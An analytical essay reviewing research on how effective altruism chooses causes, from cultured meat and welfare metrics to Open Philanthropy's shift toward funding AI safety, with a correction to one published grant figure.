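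According to Taillandier and colleagues, both groups cited ignorance as one reason to invest. This is not in itself irrational on expected-value reasoning. But if the evaluators didn't trust their calculation, their recommendation must have rested mostly on judgement, including about how far technology can replace moral persuasion. Cultured meat appeals because it could let people stop eating slaughtered animals without changing their minds about animals.

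The case is also less typical of animal charity in EA than it looks. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* reports that six of the eight farmed-animal groups the evaluator recommended for 2019 mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident in estimates of short-term improvements than in estimates of systemic change. So it was willing to back a speculative technology, but it gave most of its top ratings to work that was much easier to measure.

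Scientists and entrepreneurs working on cultured meat had mixed feelings about EA. One scientist disliked its "dogmatic thinking" and lack of humility but was glad of the money. A founder complained that people from EA started companies without relevant qualifications, and another interviewee mocked the "little, tiny equation" that effective altruists used to justify their spending. One person guessed that 20 to 40 per cent of the cultured meat community belonged to EA. If that is roughly right, some of these complaints were about colleagues as well as donors.

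### Why the measures are not neutral

Taillandier and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a formula to compare causes has already decided whose welfare counts, which benefits belong on the same scale and whose knowledge to trust. The formula still seems impartial because it treats every cause alike. They add that the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework looks rigid but leaves plenty of room for users' own intuitions.

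Animals are the clearest case. A donor can't use a randomised trial to decide how much moral weight to give them. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) notes that some people give a chicken almost no moral weight compared with a human, while others would give it at least 1 to 10 per cent. Suppose a grant could spare either 1,000 chickens or 50 people an equally bad experience. The grant should go to the chickens if each has 10 per cent of a person's weight, because together they count for as much as 100 people, but to the people if the weight is 1 per cent, because the chickens then count for only as much as 10.

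Rankings of causes also depend on how much weight they give the future. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 the careers site rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. This rating used the site's baseline assumptions, which readers could change by taking a quiz. 80,000 Hours says openly that it takes a longtermist view of importance and that people with other values can substitute their own.

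This openness fairly answers the charge that EA hides its values, and the measures aren't arbitrary. Counting 22 per cent of children as impaired instead of 0.23 per cent is a mistake on any view of whose welfare matters. The objection is stronger when it concerns power. A donor who disagrees with the weights can change them and give elsewhere, but the people who receive the pills or nets usually can't. GiveWell has partly addressed this. In a reply to GiveWell's 2022 post, its employee Miranda Kaplan explained that GiveWell had adjusted its weights after a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya similar to those its programmes serve. The respondents cared more about saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had assumed. The respondents influenced the weights, but GiveWell chose the questions and decided how to use the answers.

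### Two ideals of giving

Sociologists often describe EA as *philanthrocapitalism*, giving that borrows the methods and assumptions of business and investment. Critics of philanthrocapitalism usually focus on the power of the very rich. Taillandier and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think it overlooks ordinary donors, whom EA encourages to see themselves as experts. They find two ideals in the movement that don't fit together well.

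In the decentralised ideal, anyone with some money and the right tools can decide which problems matter, without waiting for a university or a foundation, and can back technologies that might change society radically. In the technocratic ideal, experts measure needs, direct money to where it does most good and bring about steady moral progress through technology. Donors follow the first ideal when they work out their own ranking and the second when they give to whatever GiveWell recommends, and the same person can easily do both.

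The authors point out that decentralisation has limits here, because the invitation goes only to people who are well off by world standards. They are less clear about the entrepreneur's place in EA. At one point they say that EA's belief in rule by experts challenges the idea of philanthropy led by visionary technologists, and at another that EA shares the belief that gifted individuals are the best leaders of social change. Perhaps different people in EA hold these two beliefs, but the authors don't identify who holds which.

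The tension matters for how Taillandier and her co-authors explain changes in priorities. They see these changes as the outcome of struggles between people with different moral and economic expectations. They reject some critics' view that the move from poverty towards AI is a lapse from rationality into speculation. They also reject another possible interpretation, that the move is a deduction from utilitarianism. On that account, if distance doesn't reduce a person's moral importance, then perhaps species and date of birth don't either, so concern widens from distant strangers to animals and then to future people.

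In the interviews, people who shared EA's basic principles still chose different causes, so the principles can't have determined the choice. There was no earlier period of certainty either, since donors to global health also doubted their own figures. One interviewee kept giving to malaria charities because the huge expected values of longtermism seemed "like magic numbers". Another said that people had grown tired of paying for expensive trials that found hardly any effect. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' interest in existential risk might seem out of touch to other members.

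These remarks show that people disagreed. To call the outcome the result of a struggle, one would also want to know who won and what gave them the advantage, which interview quotations do little to show.

### Crary's charge and Chappell's defence

The philosopher Alice Crary, who also wrote *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, is harsher. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that an uncritical attitude towards existing political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". Longtermists inherit EA's ambition to compare welfare from no particular standpoint. But Crary argues that nobody can understand an injustice such as racism without knowing its history and the social mechanisms that sustain it. A method that leaves these out will therefore miss the injustice and favour remedies that don't disturb its causes. She thinks longtermism owes its wealth to this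 omission, because longtermists demand so little change to the economic system that made their donors rich.

Crary's main example is climate change. She says that Ord and MacAskill consider only measures that fit present arrangements, such as clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, and rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective non-profits.

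The charge fits economic institutions better than political ones, given Bostrom's interest in world government. It also goes further than Taillandier and colleagues. They agree that EA favours change through existing social and market power, but they treat the disputes over AI as a sign that members disagree, and they reject the idea that EA's way of knowing is fundamentally flawed. Crary thinks it is, and that adjusting the metrics could not repair it.

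In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, defends effective altruism by separating its principles from its current practice. He takes its core to be that promoting everyone's welfare is very important and that people should use evidence to do more good with the resources they devote to it. These principles don't require anyone to give away everything or allow anyone to violate rights for a good result. Chappell argues that nobody can reasonably reject this core, though people can disagree about how to apply it.

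Critics complain that EA can't support systemic change. Chappell replies that EA's principles recommend working for systemic change if the total evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it. The evidence need not come from trials, and might include the historical record of civil rights activism. Chappell sees no reason why people in EA couldn't attempt a rough estimate of the harm of racism if they can attempt one for human extinction.

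This is a good answer to anyone who says that EA's principles rule out politics. It is less effective against Crary, who objects to how people in EA assess evidence. The dilemma works only if one can add up the likely benefits of a social movement and compare them with those of a malaria net, which Crary denies. But Crary then has to explain how an activist with limited time should choose between two movements without roughly comparing what each might achieve.

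Chappell barely addresses the argument of Taillandier and her co-authors. They ask who makes the measures and with what authority, whereas Chappell sets aside questions about the sociology of EA as having limited philosophical interest. The influence of a few billionaire funders is also beyond the scope of Chappell's essay. The two positions are compatible, because it can be right to want to do more good with a donation and also true that a small group of people decides what "more good" means for everyone else.

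Chappell also applies the political critique to the critics themselves, claiming that they have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children" by discouraging donations. The essay offers no evidence of how many donors the critics put off.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy deals with disagreement about values by dividing its money among several "worldviews", rather than giving everything to the cause with the highest expected value on one set of assumptions. Each worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One might favour people alive today, another animals and another the far future. *Worldview diversification*, in the version on the EA Forum, bases the case for spreading the money largely on uncertainty about which worldviews are reasonable. Ordinary investors diversify to make their returns less variable, but the essay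 explains that a funder has less reason to fear failure, because doing no good doesn't bankrupt it.

The policy is a serious answer to the charge that EA forces everything onto a single scale. Karnofsky concedes that many of the comparisons the funder would like to make depend on "very debatable, uncertain questions", and the funder allocates its money accordingly. But the policy leaves the question of authority unresolved, because the funder still chooses which worldviews to include and how much each receives.

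### How far the interviews can be trusted

Taillandier and colleagues draw on an impressive 217 interviews but don't say how many interviewees belonged to EA. Many were scientists or officials whom Vanderslott and Stephens had approached for other reasons. Vanderslott chose an initial group for their knowledge of the subject and found more people through them. This is a sensible way to reach specialists, but it tends to produce interviewees who know one another. Taillandier was studying transhumanism, so her sample probably contains a larger share of people interested in the far future than EA as a whole does.

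The quotations are anonymous, usually with no more than a job description. Anonymity makes it easier for a researcher to criticise a funder, but readers can't tell whether three sharp remarks about EA in cultured meat came from people with similar interests, or how representative the selected quotations are.

Most of the original interviews are also old. Vanderslott's ended in 2017 and Taillandier's in 2021, before Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022. The paper gives no overall dates for the 40 further interviews. People who described their doubts about longtermism in 2019 may since have become more doubtful, left the movement or changed their minds.

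## Evidence from one funder's record: how AI safety became a priority

The third case in the 2025 paper is AI safety, and it centres on a change of mind by Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. For years he declined to back the Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation working on AI risk, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016 he made AI risk one of the funder's main priorities. Karnofsky published his reasons at nearly every stage, so readers can check the account in Taillandier and colleagues against his own words.

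### Refusing the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky met supporters of the institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He never thought their worry was silly. In a June 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a good place for donors' money.

Taillandier and her co-authors begin their account in 2011, when, they say, Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend a grant to the institute. This differs slightly from their source, Karnofsky's interview notes (2011), in which the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and Karnofsky wanted to know what to tell people who already gave to it, and whether it was a "hold" or a "sell". He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten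 humanity's existence, but he had doubts about the team, which had few achievements he found impressive and few endorsements from people qualified to judge.

The full refusal came in May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) called the institute's case "both wrong and poorly argued" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his two main objections concerned the institute's hope of working out in advance how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suited humanity. Even if it succeeded and 100 of the world's most capable people checked the result, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because a small mistake would be enough and nobody could test the theory first.

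Karnofsky also objected that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive. Karnofsky expected that people could build very advanced AI as a tool, and thought the institute was increasing the danger by planning for agents.

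In the same post he called reducing existential risk a "fairly promising area for philanthropy". When he later reversed his position, he had accepted for years that the stakes could be enormous, so the change was mostly in whose view of AI he believed.

### What changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject would have its experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He explains how he came to drop this assumption in a 2016 document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the question, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal.

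In January 2014 he and his staff began a "shallow investigation", their term for a brief first look at a possible cause. They published it in August 2015 as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Taillandier and colleagues describe the investigation as informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned of the risks. The same report on Open Philanthropy's own site, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists a broader range of sources, including conversations with the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich and Stuart Russell, and an online debate in which critics answered Nick Bostrom. Two scientific advisers also helped, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

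Karnofsky says the biggest shift came from the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools and agents that he had made himself. A conference in early 2015 strengthened this impression. Taillandier and her co-authors credit the open letter that followed the conference, but Karnofsky says he did not take the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

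Technical progress mattered too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The method's success suggested to Karnofsky that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how such systems reached their decisions.

He concluded that "there simply is no mainstream academic or other field" with the relevant expertise. No one was clearly an expert, and he knew of nobody who had thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. He therefore gave very little weight to the lack of endorsements, which had once been his best evidence against the institute.

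He had made a prediction and it had failed, which is a respectable reason to change one's mind, but he was also the judge of whether the critics' arguments were any good. The 2015 report's treatment of the open letter is less convincing. According to the report, if the signatories wanted research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the risk seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without thinking about the question, which was also a reason for concern. By this reasoning, only a researcher who had studied the arguments and rejected them for good reasons could have counted against the cause, and Open Philanthropy would have decided which reasons were good.

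This part of the record is probably the most revealing for Taillandier's interest in authority. A funder who decides that a subject has no experts can help choose who becomes one. Karnofsky openly acknowledged that few people made such choices, writing that Open Philanthropy had designed its process so that "key individuals (including myself) carry major weight". He also disclosed that he shared a house with a colleague who had come from Bostrom's institute, though he thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

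### Betting on hits

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) set out the policy behind decisions like this one. Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. By that measure, he explained, a grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is no better than one of the same size with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.

The model is venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many failures. Karnofsky's examples from philanthropy include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He argues that a funder looking for such hits can't insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or work hard to avoid echo chambers. Outsiders will often think the funder is overconfident and underinformed, and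 he admits they may sometimes be right.

When a funder expects most of its grants to fail, its policy is hard to test, because a failure doesn't count against the policy. People in EA noticed this as early as December 2016, when Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out how many grants became hits and offered $1,500 to get it done.

Taillandier and colleagues say that the funder relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition" when it took up AI safety. The comparison with venture capital supports them, although the phrase understates the reading and interviewing that came first. They could have said more about the political side of the argument. Karnofsky thinks philanthropists are well suited to risky projects partly because they don't have to justify themselves to a wide audience. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still makes this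 case, contrasting itself with governments, which must answer to voters. This is easy to accept for research on wheat, but harder when the funder hopes to influence how governments handle a technology that affects everyone, because it doesn't have to persuade the people affected.

The funder applied the policy to AI in 2016. In a post titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky judged the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. Tractability had long been his main reservation. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years. Progress since then makes that estimate look cautious, though it doesn't show that the grants have reduced the danger. He also warned that well-meant publicity could do harm, for example by provoking premature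 regulation.

### The astronomical calculation

Longtermists have another route to the same priority. In a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

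Now suppose that someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. To see what this does to a ranking, imagine a donor with $10 million. Assume that malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, and that the same sum spent on AI safety would buy Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk.

| Use of $10 million | Lives saved in expectation |
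|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2,000 |
| AI safety, counting only the 8 billion people alive now | 80 |
| AI safety, counting future people as well | 100,000,000 |

The nets save many more lives if only living people count, but the research saves 50,000 times as many as the nets if future people count too. But the reduction in risk is an assumption. If the true figure were 10⁻¹⁴, the research would save 100 lives, fewer than the nets. The figure could even be negative, because research meant to reduce a risk can increase it. Karnofsky had this concern about the institute's plans in 2012.

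People in EA raise this objection themselves. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier and colleagues that astronomical quantities of future welfare counted against the malaria and deworming agenda. He accepted that the argument was speculative and hoped it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". MacAskill has pointed out that longtermism is compatible with any factual view about how best to improve the long-run future, so a longtermist still needs a separate argument for choosing AI.

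The calculation explains the views of some EA philosophers better than it explains this funder's decision. In 2011 and 2012 Karnofsky rejected what he called "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh everything else. Staff at the institute also rejected it. He had also read Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" and thought Bostrom had drawn a very unusual conclusion from simple logic, without deep investigation. Karnofsky's 2016 case uses expected value, but with a probability of 10 per cent rather than one in a hundred million. Bostrom clearly influenced him, as Bell and Taillandier say, but mostly through the 2014 book and AI researchers' response to it.

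### Leaders, members and recruits

The paper's interviewees saw a gap between activists and "the elite of the movement", meaning Ord, MacAskill and Karnofsky. The gap mattered because a member who disliked the turn to AI could keep giving to malaria charities but had no say in how Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, spent its money.

Two interviewees from computer science differed in how far moral arguments drew them into AI safety. One, a graduate student, had at first resisted EA's claims about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after population ethics led him to give more weight to the welfare of future people, and he reconsidered his career. The other, a professor, said that he might spend more time on AI safety "if I were a better person", but that he would lose his funding and could not support as many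 students.

The student's remark fits the authors' view that people chose AI safety for moral more than scientific reasons, though two people are too few to show how common this was. The professor's remark is more useful for thinking about money, because he already felt some pull towards the subject but the cost kept him away, and a grant can change that.

### Checking the grants

Taillandier and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. They say this included $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, $211 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $14 million for MIRI. These sums total $255 million, which would leave about $15 million for all other recipients over the eight years.

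The Berkeley figure is wrong. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* dates the first grant to the centre, which Stuart Russell leads, to August 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the renewal, and Open Philanthropy lists a small supplement between the two.

| Grant to Berkeley for the centre | Amount |
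|---|---|
| Launch, August 2016, over five years | $5,555,550 |
| Supplement for graduate and postdoctoral research, over two years | $200,000 |
| Renewal, January 2021, over five years | $11,955,246 |
| Total | $17,710,796 |

The correct sum is therefore about $17.7 million, less than a tenth of the published figure. Open Philanthropy also supported the centre indirectly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit that collaborates with it. The initiative received $705,000 to continue that collaboration, $1,126,160 for computing and $500,000 for interns. These three grants bring the total to about $20 million, and earlier support for the initiative in 2017 and 2019 may add a little more. One guess is that a misplaced decimal point turned $21.1 million into $211 million.

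The correction lowers one university centre's share of the total from 78 per cent to under 7 per cent. If the other figures are right, more than $200 million went to recipients the paper doesn't name in that passage. This barely weakens the paper's main argument, because a funder trying to build a whole field would have good reason to spread its grants widely.

Bell and Taillandier give a different total, "more than $300 million" since 2015, citing Open Philanthropy's figures from 2023. The extra year can't explain much of the gap, since the funder had barely started on AI in 2015. The two totals may cover different categories of grant, or come from the database at different times. Both are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is precise enough to show how spending changed from year to year.

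### Who pays for AI safety now

When it announced its new name on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and now worked with several major donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had contributed over $300 million, mostly for global health. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna therefore probably still provide most of its money for AI. Staff at Coefficient Giving said they planned to expand the partnership with the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and would keep funding groups that help the EA community grow. Most of the AI work is now in a Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Karnofsky left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later* (2016).

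How much the funder spends on AI today is less clear. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates the total since 2014 at about $336 million, including roughly $46 million in 2023. It says the $336 million is 12 per cent of all the funder's grants, which implies that those grants total $2.8 billion. The estimate must therefore be older than the $4 billion figure in the press release, and is a poor guide to spending in 2026.

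The same site calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work, but adds that most safety research takes place inside the companies building the most advanced models. Those companies pay for it themselves, so Coefficient Giving can be the largest outside donor and still fund a minority of the work. Governments also contribute. Britain, for example, set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, which later became the AI Security Institute.

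### Did the money make the field?

Taillandier and her co-authors write that EA sought to reshape computer science "by remaking academic fields from within". This is well supported as a description of what the funder wanted. When Open Philanthropy announced the first Berkeley grant, it said that an academic centre could help in "establishing AI safety research as a field". Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles, and his 2016 post noted that few people at the existing safety organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research. EA was still largely outside the field and was using grants to enter it.

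Grant records don't show whether the money worked, because they don't show what the recipients would have done without it. Russell had publicly agreed with Bostrom about the problem before the Berkeley centre existed, so Open Philanthropy didn't have to convince him, but it did help him hire people and train students. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Karnofsky worried that so much new attention meant the cause was no longer neglected.

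Progress in AI complicates the question further. Advances in deep learning helped persuade Karnofsky, and they also gave scientists, companies and governments their own reasons to worry. Safety research could therefore have grown alongside the grants without the grants being the main cause. Rapid progress would probably have produced a good deal of safety research anyway, if only because companies need their products to do what customers ask.

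But the companies' work can't be neatly separated from EA's contribution. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy, and Amodei advised the funder years before he ran a company of his own. Karnofsky thought that attention to AI risk up to 2016 was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in EA. He was well placed to know, but he made the claim while explaining why he had started to fund them.

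A researcher could get better evidence by comparing students who received safety grants with similar students who narrowly missed out, and checking who was still working on the subject five years later. The grants probably mattered most to people like the professor who feared losing his funding, and least to people like Russell, who had already made up their minds.
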